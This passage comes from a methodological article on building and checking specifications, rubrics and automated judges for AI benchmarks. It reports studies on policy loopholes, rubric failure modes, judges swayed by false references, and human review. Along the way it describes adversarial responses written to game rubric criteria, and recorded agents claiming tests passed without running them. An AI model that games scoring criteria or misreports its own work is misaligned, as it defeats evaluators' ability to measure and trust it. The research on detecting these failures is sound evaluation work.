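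No retail task was affected, although the retail policy also has gaps. For example, it allows only one change per order without specifying whether a failed attempt counts. The shop's software resolves this ambiguity because a changed order loses its "pending" status and the tools reject any further change. An airline booking usually keeps its status after a change, so an agent can upgrade the cabin and then try to change the flight. According to the airline policy, the system also doesn't check whether a customer qualifies for cancellation or compensation. Cao counts 32 built-in policy checks in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools.

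Cao argues that loopholes matter when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce. This is plausible, but the airline policy is both more complicated and less strictly enforced, so comparing the two domains can't show whether complexity or weak enforcement matters more. Some retail answers may also be wrong, even though no retail tasks were affected. Choi and colleagues found gaps behind three retail tasks. In one, the gold action replaces a broken chair with an identical one, while the policy allows exchanges only for a different option of the same product. Cao had considered identical exchanges and judged the policy text clear. If Cao is right, the gold action contradicts the policy.

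The size of the effect is much less certain than the existence of the loopholes. According to Cao, difficulty doesn't explain the lower success rate, because harder tasks should lower the strongest model's success rate least. But a task could be one of the seven only if at least one run failed it, whereas the other 43 could include tasks that every run passed. This difference in selection alone widens the gap between the two groups' average success rates.

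Many failures on the seven tasks were also unrelated to ambiguity. Seven of Kimi's runs on the two certificate tasks stopped because of tool errors or missing data. Mistral failed Task 45 three times by breaking restrictions it had just stated correctly, and failed another task twice after accepting a customer's false claim to gold membership. These account for 12 of the 53 failures. For Kimi and Mistral, the difference of about five points could easily be due to chance, since a success rate based on 28 runs has a standard error of about nine points. A single author made all the classifications, with AI help in spotting candidate gaps.

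Choi and colleagues provide better evidence that wording can cause failures of this kind. They wrote three new cases for each policy gap they had found, and a one-sentence clarification to close each gap. On the new airline cases, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 1% of runs with the original policy and 90% with the clarifications, while its success rate on the original tasks was almost the same (66% and 68%). The model could clearly do the work once the policy stated what the authors wanted. These results don't show that the authors' answers are right, because each clarification states the answer that the scorer counts as correct.

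### Repairing the case or the policy

The τ³-bench revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven on Cao's list. Each repair altered a customer's instructions or the expected behaviour, and none altered the policy text. The results for two tasks that depend on the cabin-upgrade clause look odd when compared.

In Task 32, a customer with a basic economy booking wants a nonstop flight on the same day. In the revised version, the customer asks to upgrade first and then change the flights, and the gold action is to do both. In Task 45, a customer with a family emergency wants a refund or a new date. In the revised version, the customer won't upgrade under any circumstances, and the gold action is to refuse every request. Upgrading in order to change the flights is therefore correct in Task 32 but wrong in Task 45.

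Cao presents these as opposite answers to the same policy question. They don't strictly contradict each other, because an agent that considers the route legal can pass both by doing what each customer asks. But an agent that considers it illegal still fails Task 32, and nothing in the policy corrects that reading. The old problem also returns if someone writes a case about a customer who would accept an upgrade but hasn't thought of one.

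A sentence in the policy would cover all of these cases. Cao suggests one that forbids agents to propose an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly requests it. The refund policy needs a similar addition. If the owner adds that the 30 days run from the arrival of the last parcel, the answer for the lamp becomes "refund", and the author can also correct every other case with a split delivery. Rewriting the lamp customer's message so that the order arrived in one parcel would fix only that case.

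The specification should accept every defensible action when the author can't change the policy, perhaps because it is a law or the test is meant to use the company's real wording. Cao also recommends reporting scores with and without the affected cases, so readers can see how much those cases change the scores.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Rubrics need a longer checklist, because a list of criteria can be defective even when each criterion is true. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe nine failure modes, which they call RIFT. They developed the list over four rounds from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. A model proposed the first categories from the experts' comments, and the experts revised them.

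The examples below come from an imaginary rubric for the toaster case, in which the assistant should refuse a refund because the customer asked 45 days after delivery.

| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Nothing defines the standard | "The reply is professional" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact but has nothing to check it against | "Gives the correct last day for returns", with no date |
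| Non-atomic | One item combines several requirements | 10 points for "refuses, explains why and stays polite" |
| Missing criteria | No item covers a requirement | Nothing checks whether the assistant refused |
| Rigid | The item is stricter than the task | "Uses the words 'return period'" |
| Redundant criteria | Two items reward the same thing | "Explains that the deadline has passed" and "explains that the request is too late" |
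| Hackability | Padding earns the points | "Mentions the policy at least three times" |
| Misaligned | The item rewards the wrong goal | "Offers store credit as a goodwill gesture" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items outweigh essential ones | 1 point for refusing, 5 for using the customer's name |

Some of these defects have simple tests. The author can check whether a criterion is redundant by deleting it and seeing whether the rubric still evaluates the same things. Aich and colleagues check whether a rubric is hackable by asking whether someone could easily get full marks with a poor response. Missing criteria don't show in the finished rubric, so the author needs the separate list of requirements from step 4 to find them.

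The list of failure modes isn't final. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version with eight modes in three groups. The current nine don't include criteria with contradictory conditions, which Roy and colleagues check for separately.

### Which criteria are essential

A panel of experts can help to decide whether each criterion belongs in the rubric. Each expert labels it essential or not, and the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 for workplace tests, turns the votes into a number between −1 and 1:

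CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the criterion essential. If four of five experts call it essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. If three do, it is 0.2, and if two do, it is −0.2. A low value is a reason to reconsider the criterion, but it doesn't show why the experts rejected it.

The "expert panel" in the experiments by Aich and colleagues was GPT-5.5 playing five roles. The model read the task, invented five suitable experts, such as a cardiologist and an ambulance service's medical director for a task about emergency heart care, and voted as each of them. The five roles are likely to share the model's mistakes, so a ratio of 1 from this panel is weaker evidence than agreement among five real specialists.

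Aich and colleagues started with 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from GDPval, a test of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. They made 720 damaged versions by adding one of eight defects at a time (all except miscalibrated weighting). In most versions, the defect affected half of the criteria. They then measured 17 properties of each rubric, including the average content validity ratio, the number of criteria and the amount of repetition.

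A simple statistical classifier identified the defect from these measurements in 75.0% of the versions with half of their criteria damaged, where guessing would give 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and had to name the defect directly, did so in 56.7%. The classifier had a large advantage because it used the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original and had learned from labelled examples, whereas Claude saw only the task and one rubric. Claude could also answer "none", because its test included the 60 originals. An author with a new draft, like Claude, has no clean version to compare it with, so the 75.0% does not estimate how well the method would work on a real draft.

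Claude identified none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification, and it judged only 18% of the originals healthy. Some of its objections to the originals may have been correct, since nobody had established that those rubrics were free of defects. Still, asking a model "what is wrong with this rubric?" is not enough. The author should check, for each criterion, that the judge will have the date, figure or source it needs.

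The content validity ratio also misses some defects. It fell sharply when criteria became hackable, rigid or misaligned, and it did so again when three other models served as the panel. But it hardly changed when criteria were removed, because the panel votes only on those that remain. Another measure, the average relevance of the criteria to the task, rose when Aich and colleagues merged criteria into vague bundles. A team that revises rubrics to raise such an average will end up with fewer, broader criteria, which are harder to score.

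### Weights that run backwards

Good criteria can still produce bad scores if they are weighted wrongly. Suppose the toaster rubric gives 1 point for refusing the refund, 3 for stating the deadline and 5 for using the customer's name. All five experts consider the refusal essential, three consider the deadline essential, and none consider the name essential. An assistant that pays the refund can still get 8 of the 9 points by stating the deadline and using the name.

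Aich and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing the order of the weights with the order of the content validity ratios. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same range as Kendall's tau and would be −1 for the toaster rubric. They could calculate it for only 48 of the 60 expert-written rubrics, because in the other 12 every criterion had the same ratio. The average was only 0.195, and 10 of the 48 had a negative correlation, which means that higher weights tended to go to criteria with lower ratios.

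These 10 rubrics need rechecking, but they aren't necessarily wrong. The judgement of what is essential came from the simulated panel, and each ratio is based on five votes. Because the average correlation is so close to zero, some rubrics would have slightly negative correlations by chance. The human experts may also have had information about the tasks that GPT-5.5 lacked.

Aich and colleagues also did a second calculation, which doesn't depend on the order of the weights. For each rubric, they took the essential criterion with the fewest points and calculated how much of the score a response would keep if it failed only that one. The average was 95%. Long rubrics almost guarantee a result like this because each criterion has a small share of the total. This is another reason to make essential requirements conditions for passing and keep them out of the weighted score.

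### Attacking the wording

An author who rereads a rubric usually imagines ordinary responses, so can miss that a criterion rewards a bad one. To find these weaknesses, Roy and colleagues use a model to write responses meant to score well on each criterion while defeating that criterion's purpose. The judge scores these attacks from 0 to 10. If a response gets at least 7, another model, without access to the score, classifies it as genuine or an exploit. The verified fool rate is the share of all attacks that score at least 7 and are classified as exploits.

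A criterion for refund requests might reward a reply for "explaining the return policy accurately". An attacker could write a reply that states the policy correctly and then promises a refund the policy doesn't allow. A judge that applies the criterion literally would give this reply a high score because the explanation is accurate.

To repair a criterion, Roy and colleagues collect exploits that fooled the judge, responses it scored correctly, good responses it rejected, and borderline or unstable cases. A model reads these and proposes a revision from a fixed set of edits. It can limit when the criterion applies, withhold credit for a particular feature, cap the score, split the criterion, replace an abstract word with something observable, add an example of a deceptive response, or stop strengths from making up for a particular failure. A cap would suit the refund criterion, such as "no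 more than 2 out of 10 if the reply promises money that the policy doesn't allow".

A revision can have at most 150 words and two clauses against gaming, which keeps the criterion from becoming a list of old attacks. The procedure keeps the revision only if it lowers the fool rate on separate responses without reducing agreement between judges by more than a set amount.

| Rubrics built from four sets of human preferences | Verified fool rate | Agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha) |
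|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 46.4% | 0.531 |
| Revised, with agreement protected | 36.0% | 0.519 |
| Revised for the lowest fool rate | 29.9% | 0.488 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, as kappa does, but can handle more than two raters and scores on a scale. When agreement was protected, it fell very little, though more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. Agreement is a poor guide to how easily a rubric can be fooled. Among the rubrics from other methods that Roy and colleagues tested, one set had an alpha of 0.558 and a fool rate of 51.7%, while another had a lower alpha of 0.319 and a lower fool rate of 29.7%.

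All of these rates depend on the model that decides what counts as an exploit. Three people checked its decisions, and a majority of them confirmed 72.7% of its exploit labels. If that share was the same before and after the revision, the revision would still have reduced confirmed exploits, from about 34% of attacks to about 26%.

The rule for accepting a revision doesn't measure how many good responses the new wording rejects. The revisions probably did no general harm, since accuracy in predicting which of two responses people preferred barely changed (65.0% before and 64.9% after). But comparing two responses can't show whether the pass mark has become too strict for both. The fixed set of old responses used to detect a drifting standard can also detect this problem, if it includes some unusual responses that certainly deserve to pass. If the judge applies the new cap to "I can't refund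 this, but the manufacturer might", the criterion needs another edit.

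## What an automated judge does with a wrong or incomplete specification

Checks will always miss some errors, so a judge will eventually receive a wrong specification. In the example of the kettle that no longer heats, the author wrote "store credit" although the policy requires a full refund. The judge can follow the specification and fail an assistant that pays the refund. It can also ignore the specification and grade by its own idea of what the customer should get. The refund would then pass, and the author might never notice the mistake.

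Researchers have produced both outcomes by deliberately giving judges false answers to grade against.

### Marking correct physics answers down

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written one answer to each question, and three people had marked them. Each judge marked every answer under three conditions: with no solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five judges, made the false solutions by mechanically changing the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or introducing a factor-of-ten error. The judges had instructions to compare answers strictly with the solution, but to credit an alternative method if it was clearly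 correct.

| Judge | Error, no solution | Error, false solution | Rank correlation, no solution | Rank correlation, false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.744 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.640 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.589 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.619 |

The error is the average difference between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. The correct solution reduced this error for every judge, to between 0.065 and 0.112. The false solution at least doubled it for every judge except DeepSeek, whose error was already the highest.

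Good answers lost the most marks. People had given full marks to 652 of the answers, and judges given the false solution took away between 29% and 60% of those marks on average. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer.

The rank correlation between the judges' marks and the human marks fell but stayed fairly high, probably because the judges didn't fully follow the false solutions. A judge that did would have given almost every answer a mark close to zero, leaving little difference between answers to rank. The judges either gave some marks for correct working or sometimes disregarded the false solution, and the averages don't show which.

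This result is only weak evidence that a benchmark would rank models correctly. Each question was answered only once, so the correlation compares answers to different questions, whereas a benchmark ranks models on the same questions. When a question's specification is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point, while a weaker model that would have answered incorrectly anyway loses nothing. A few such questions can reverse a close ranking even if the judge's marks still correlate well with human marks.

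### Rejecting answers that match the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that judges often don't follow a false reference answer to a factual question. They tested thirteen judges on four sets of questions and replaced the references in two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same set. For example, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that fitted the question, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what makes up Iceland.

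The judges then graded two answers against each false reference, one that gave the true answer and one that repeated the false reference. A judge that always followed the reference would fail the first and pass the second, and so would have 100% in every column below.

| Random swaps | Fails the true answer (general knowledge) | Fails the true answer (science) | Passes the matching answer (general knowledge) | Passes the matching answer (science) |
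|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 85.5% | 26.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.6% | 23.1% | 74.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 88.7% | 83.9% | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 83.6% | 74.6% | 98.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 91.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

When the reference was wrong, GPT-4o failed most of the true answers, which contradicted it, and most of the false answers that matched it. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to overriding the reference completely on the science questions, where it passed 77% of the true answers. GPT-5 followed the reference almost every time.

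Random swaps probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary benchmarks, because few authors would write a reference as implausible as one naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. When the false reference was plausible, GPT-4o passed 60% to 80% of the answers that matched it, compared with 14% to 43% after random swaps.

Judges can also override references that nobody has tampered with. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a manual check of 30 Gemini 2.5 Flash verdicts found one error, in which the judge overrode the reference. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference assumed that the user wanted to know about the cast of the 2003 film. The model replied that the two characters have no names, which answers a more obvious reading of the question, and the judge passed it. This verdict was arguably better than the one the reference required, because the reference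 reflected only one of several defensible readings.

### Why one study finds obedience and the other doesn't

The two studies conflict less when one compares the same kind of answer. GPT-3.5 wrote its physics answers without seeing the false solutions, so few of them can have matched one by accident. Yeadon and colleagues therefore mostly tested whether judges reject correct answers that contradict the false solution. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o also rejected such answers. It stopped following the reference when an answer matched a false one, a case the physics study hardly tested.

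A judge's own knowledge also affects how well it follows a wrong reference. In one version of their experiment, Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference. The gap between the judges' accuracy with original and swapped references almost vanished, so the judges could compare answers with a wrong reference. The gap was larger when the false reference named a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges hold weaker beliefs about quickly changing facts, which fits the results, although they didn't measure the strength of those beliefs.

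Without any solution, Gemini's average error was only 0.092, so it could recognise most of the correct physics answers that it later marked down. Judges may follow physics solutions partly because they can't recall the result of a calculation as they can recall Shere Khan, but this is conjecture and can't be the whole explanation.

Instructions have a limited effect. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the accuracy gap after random swaps from 37.3 to 22.5 percentage points on the general-knowledge questions. Asking it to reason step by step narrowed the gap for plausible swaps from 13.0 to 8.1 points but widened it slightly for random ones, to 40.3. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge cited facts that contradicted the reference.

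The two studies also used different judges. GPT-5 followed references in one study, and its successor GPT-5.2 relied heavily on false solutions in the other, so newer models may simply be more likely to follow what they are given. No experiment has varied the judge, the task and the instructions together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

A judge should be more likely to follow the expected action for the refund assistant, because its training didn't cover this particular shop's rules. A label such as "refuse" for a question about drugs or weapons is more likely to conflict with what the judge learned in training. Both predictions are untested guesses.

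### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A true reference can still cause wrong verdicts when it lists only some of the acceptable responses. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, collected 26 answers that an existing dataset marks as incorrect but that their annotators found factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.291 and 0.339. Judges that also received retrieved facts gave them average scores between 0.645 and 0.780.

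These 26 answers were a selected sample on which reference-only judges were bound to do badly, so the scores don't show how common the problem is. A later test of 998 new answers gives a better idea. Annotators labelled 400 of them after looking up the facts themselves, without seeing the references. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks as incorrect are correct, while only about 4% of those it marks as correct are wrong. Almost all the errors are acceptable answers marked as incorrect.

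Their own grader accepts an answer as correct if it matches the reference. For other answers, it uses a short note of facts that a model compiled from Wikipedia. That model is given only the question, so the answer can't influence the search. If the note isn't enough to decide, the grader relies on the judge's own knowledge.

| On fresh answers | Average marks lost by correct answers | Average marks given to wrong answers |
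|---|---|---|
| Judge with references only, yes or no | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| Grader with references and retrieved facts | 0.082 | 0.073 |

The extra facts more than halved the penalty on correct answers, but wrong answers also scored higher. Which grader is better depends on whether it is worse to penalise correct answers or to give credit to wrong ones. Retrieval helps only when the missing information is public. A judge could not find out by searching whether the 30 days for the lamp start with the first parcel or the last.

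### Correct references still help

Giving the judge no reference at all would be the wrong response to these failures. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 questions with answers, and added 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Experts judged 1,200 model responses, and the study then tested whether language models reached the same verdicts. In one version of the test, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair.

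| Kappa between GPT-4o and the experts | Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | Questions it answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer as reference | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written reference | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A judge that can't solve a problem is a poor judge of other solutions unless somebody supplies the answer. Letting the judge write the answer makes its grading even worse on the problems it gets wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found this when the judge first answered the question and then graded against its own answer.

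The correctness of the reference matters most. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa of five judges was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to make them wrong. Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references they reviewed in MT-Bench were incorrect or had invalid reasoning.

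The kappas with human-written references are probably somewhat inflated, because the experts saw the same references when they judged the responses, and the experts for the finance questions were on the team that wrote the references.

References also help less when many different responses are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), from the company Hosho, studied judges that check news summaries for factual errors. When the judge saw only the summary under test, its balanced accuracy was 0.565, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a correct reference summary did not improve this (0.552). When the judge also had the original article, adding the reference removed 82% of the improvement in precision that the article had brought. A good summary leaves out facts that another good summary includes, so a judge may mistake a harmless difference for an error. For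 a task like this, the source document is more useful to the judge than a reference answer.

### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

A judge's verdict may also depend too much on the wording of a rubric criterion and too little on the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts on HealthBench from the text of each criterion alone, without the medical conversation or the response. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses.

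A classifier may be able to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone because some criteria are harder to meet, not because the judge ignores responses. Few responses will satisfy "warns about a rare interaction between these two drugs", for example, so a classifier can learn to predict a fail for criteria of this kind. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this explanation and don't claim to have shown a cause. A follow-up study could test it by predicting human verdicts from the same text. If that worked equally well, difficulty would be the likelier explanation.

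They also ran two experiments that test the judge more directly. In the first, they kept the criterion fixed and compared the judge's verdicts on a response written to meet it and one written to violate it. The verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the response fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's.

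These rates are low, but they come from a single small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model wrote the altered responses and criteria. Some of the reversals also may not have required a new verdict. For example, a response that doesn't mention aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". In 82.4% of the cases for the first model, the judge found neither the original criterion nor its reversal satisfied, and some of those verdicts could be right.

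### What agreement among judges can't show

Adding more judges doesn't correct for a wrong specification, and agreement among them doesn't show that the specification is right. In the physics study, averaging the marks of all five judges gave an error of 0.316 with the false solutions, compared with 0.127 without any solution. The judges were all given the same wrong text, so their marks were wrong in the same direction and averaging couldn't remove the error.

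Judges can also make the same mistake without a shared text. When they were given no solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that people had marked as worthless. Most of these answers looked plausible and used the right units but had the wrong number. When the judges were given the correct solutions, this happened with only two answers. Judges can therefore agree because they share a text or because they share habits, and neither kind of agreement shows that the specification is valid.

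A change of verdict is more useful. The author can have the judge grade the same responses twice, once with the specification and once with only the policy, and then reread every case where the verdict changes. For the kettle, the judge would probably pass the refund when given clause 3 and fail it when given "store credit". Many of the differences will be the judge's mistakes. The method also misses any error that the author and the judge share, so it can't replace an independent human check of the specification.

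### Altering the specification in 30 cases

Before relying on a judge, an author can measure how closely it follows the text. The test uses specifications that the author has made wrong on purpose:

1. Choose 30 cases whose correct action is beyond doubt. For each, take one response that meets the specification and one that clearly does something else.
2. Grade both under the original specification. Replace any case in which the judge doesn't pass the first response and fail the second.
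3. Rewrite the specification so that it requires what the second response does. Leave the rest of the judge's input as it is.
4. Grade both again, and count the case as followed only if the first response now fails and the second passes.

For the toaster that a customer wants to return after 45 days, the original specification is "refuse" and the altered one is "refund the full price", so a reply that promises a full refund should now pass. The alterations should resemble mistakes that an author could make, such as applying the wrong clause or miscounting the days, because judges respond differently to absurd ones. It also matters to test two responses per case, a correct one that should now fail and a wrong one that should now pass. If Lee and colleagues had tested only whether correct responses now fail, GPT-4o would have appeared to follow the altered specifications.

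If the verdicts follow the specification in 28 of the 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 98%, so the test can't distinguish a judge that usually follows the specification from one that almost always does. A high count also means that nearly every error in a specification will produce a wrong verdict. Checking the specifications will then help the author more than finding a better judge.

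A count of 12 (an interval of about 25% to 58%) means the score depends heavily on something other than the written specification. Correcting an expected action may leave the verdict unchanged, and any formula that adjusts scores for specification errors will be unreliable if it assumes the judge follows the text. The author should read the judge's explanations before choosing a remedy. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, most cases where a judge passed a response that contradicted a wrong reference came from a reasoning error, such as stating that the two agreed. The judge had identified the reference as wrong in only some of them.

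If the judge was careless, the author needs a stronger judge, or a program if the expected behaviour is a single action. If the judge overrode the specification deliberately, the author can first try telling it to grade only by the specification, then repeat the test. A judge that was also given the shop's policy may have followed the policy instead of the altered text. Such a judge would have graded the kettle case correctly, but it would also apply its own reading of the policy to the lamp, and the author can't see which reading it chose.

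The count applies only to the kind of case tested. After random swaps, GPT-4o passed 14% of matching answers in one question set and 43% in another, so an evaluation that mixes refund questions with medical or legal ones needs a separate set of 30 cases for each topic.

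## Having independent people check the specification

Deliberately altering specifications shows how closely a judge follows the author's text, but not whether the author was right to write "store credit" for the kettle. To check that, someone other than the author has to read the policy and decide what the customer should get. Many studies report that people validated an automated evaluation, but this can mean any of three checks, one of which would never reveal an error in the kettle specification.

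### What each check can reveal

| Check | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer decides | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification check | The policy and the customer's case | What the assistant should do | A wrong, incomplete or debatable specification |
| Judge check | The author's specification and a response | Whether the response meets the specification | A judge that misapplies its instructions |
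| End-to-end check | The policy, the case and a response, but not the specification | Whether the response is acceptable | A wrong final verdict, whatever the cause |

Suppose the assistant refunds the customer whose kettle no longer heats, and the judge fails the assistant for not giving store credit. In a specification check, the reviewer reads clause 3 and writes "full refund", which contradicts the author. In an end-to-end check, the reviewer passes the refund, which contradicts the judge. In a judge check, the reviewer compares the refund with the words "store credit" and fails it, as the judge did.

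An end-to-end check comes closest to measuring what readers of a score want to know, but a disagreement doesn't show whether the author, the judge or the reviewer made the mistake. The check also misses errors that cancel out, as when the specification wrongly requires "store credit" but the judge ignores that and passes a response offering a refund. A specification check finds the error whatever the judge does. It also needs no model responses, so the author can arrange it before testing any model.

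Even an independent reviewer can't do an end-to-end check by working from the author's specifications. In the refund set, the author mistakenly believed that opened items only ever get store credit, which made 12 specifications wrong. If the assistant follows the policy and the judge follows the specifications, reviewers who use the specifications will agree with all 200 verdicts, while reviewers who use the policy will agree with only 188, or 94%. Telling reviewers to overrule any specification they consider wrong helps only if they notice the mistake.

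Even a careful check of the judges has this limit. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translating part of a harmful request into Chinese or Spanish changes how often models refuse it. Two language models judged whether each response was a refusal and, separately, whether it contained usable harmful content. Two people then labelled 185 of the responses without knowing the model, the language arrangement or the judges' labels. They agreed on 183 refusal labels, and one judge matched the final human labels on 182 responses and the other on 183.

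This is strong evidence that the judges apply the definition of refusal the way people do. But the reviewers had the same rubric, which counts a response as a refusal if it declines, deflects or replaces the requested content with a safety warning. A reviewer could reasonably object that deflecting a question is different from refusing it, but couldn't express that objection in labels that have to follow the rubric.

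### Reviewing the refund cases

For the refund set, a review could go like this:

1. Choose two people who know how to apply the policy, wrote none of the cases and gain nothing from a high or low score.
2. Sort the cases into groups (strata), for example by the clauses that apply, and draw some at random from each group. For an end-to-end check, also draw responses from every model, and include passes as well as failures.
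3. Give each reviewer the policy, the customer's message and the order record. Ask for every action the reviewer would accept, with the clause that supports it.
4. Only then show the author's specification. Ask whether it is also acceptable, and record this answer separately from the earlier one.
5. Use other reviewers, or other cases, for the end-to-end check. Hide the specification, the name of the model and the judge's verdict.
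6. Allow "cannot be determined" as an answer, and ask what information is missing.
7. Send disagreements to another qualified person, without revealing which answer is the author's. The author may explain the case but doesn't get the deciding vote.
8. Keep all the original answers, along with the final decisions and the reasons for them.

The reviewers should not have learned the policy from the author. Two colleagues the author trained may share the mistaken belief about opened items, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. At least one reviewer could come from another branch or from the team that wrote the policy.

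The sample should include responses that the judge passed, because a judge using the wrong specification for the kettle also passes assistants that wrongly give store credit. Reviewers who saw only failures would find the correct refunds that the judge rejected but miss the store credits it accepted. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling without regard to the judges' labels. They divided 6,830 responses into 36 groups, one for each combination of four models and nine language arrangements, and drew five or six from each.

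"Cannot be determined" should mean that a fact is missing, for example because the order record has no delivery date. In the lamp case, the facts are complete but the policy supports two actions, so a reviewer should list both. If the form forces a single choice in either situation, some answers will be guesses that look like firm opinions. When Zhou and colleagues measured how often their reviewers agreed about harmful content, they left out two uncertain ratings instead of counting them as "no".

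They handled disagreements less strictly, since the authors themselves settled the five labels still in dispute. This can hardly have changed the results, because there were 370 labels in total, and readers can recalculate the results from both reviewers' original ratings, which are in the archive. Letting authors settle disagreements would matter more in a specification check, where they would be ruling on objections to their own text.

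### Answering first or approving the author's text

Many checks skip step 3 and show the reviewer the author's answer straight away. Reviewing an answer takes less time than working one out, and it catches obvious mistakes. But a reviewer who sees "store credit, clause 2" may confirm that clause 2 mentions store credit and never read clause 3.

In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used both methods on one benchmark. It contains 1,000 records of agents at work, and the models under test judge whether each agent behaved safely. Every unsafe record also has labels for the source of the risk, the kind of failure (one of 14) and the resulting harm. Five members of the author team checked whether each record supported its existing labels. Two of them reviewed each record, and a third settled disagreements. They changed the safe-or-unsafe label on only five records, but changed the failure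 label on 67, about 13% of the 497 unsafe records.

Three graduate students then labelled 50 of the unsafe records from scratch, using the written definitions. Their choices matched the corrected failure labels in 70%, 60% and 72% of cases. For the source of the risk and the harm, their choices matched in 84.7% of cases on average.

Even after the audit, people who started from the definitions chose a different kind of failure about a third of the time. The share of wrong labels may be smaller, because some failure types are hard to tell apart, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and annotators have to pick one even when several fit. The students may also have made more mistakes than the auditors. It would have helped to show the students the official labels afterwards and ask whether they accepted them. A student who chose "failure to validate tool outputs" might have accepted "flawed planning"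 as an equally good description, or explained why it was wrong.

The best model matched only 16.5% of the failure labels, so ambiguity can't explain most of its errors. If models reach the students' average of 67%, further gains will be hard to interpret, because a model could improve by diagnosing failures better or just by learning which of two defensible labels the authors prefer.

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relied on approval. It turns recordings of real agents into tests. A developer describes a bad habit, such as claiming that tests passed without running them, and the system searches for recordings in which an agent did this. It cuts each recording just before the mistake and asks other models to continue from there. Three judges score the next step from 0 to 5 using a rubric for that habit, and an average of at least 4 is a pass.

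Two of eight annotators reviewed each of 100 cases, drawn at random within types of behaviour. They saw the developer's description, the recording, the events the system had picked out as evidence, the rubric and one model's response, but not the judges' scores or the model's name. In 84 cases, both annotators confirmed that the recording showed the described behaviour. In 11 only one did, in four both rejected it, and in one both chose "insufficient information". The success rate is 84% if both have to confirm and 95% if one is enough, so a report of such a check should state how many annotators had to confirm a case.

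This question tests whether the case is about the right behaviour. The annotators separately rated the rubrics, which define what the model should have done instead, and both gave at least 4 out of 5 in 90 of the 100 cases. Their most common complaint, with 21 mentions, was that the boundaries between neighbouring scores were unclear. The annotators weren't asked to write down a good next step before reading the rubric, so their high ratings are only weak evidence that the rubrics contain every important requirement.

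An author who can only ask reviewers to approve specifications can still measure how attentive they are by putting one deliberate mistake into each of ten specifications, mixing these with the others and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch seven of the ten and also find six real mistakes, the set probably contains about 6 / 0.7, or nearly nine, real mistakes. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for a detection rate of seven in ten runs from about 40% to 89%, which corresponds to between 7 and 15 real mistakes. It also assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones, but reviewers will miss any mistake that they share with the author.

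### What published checks have tested

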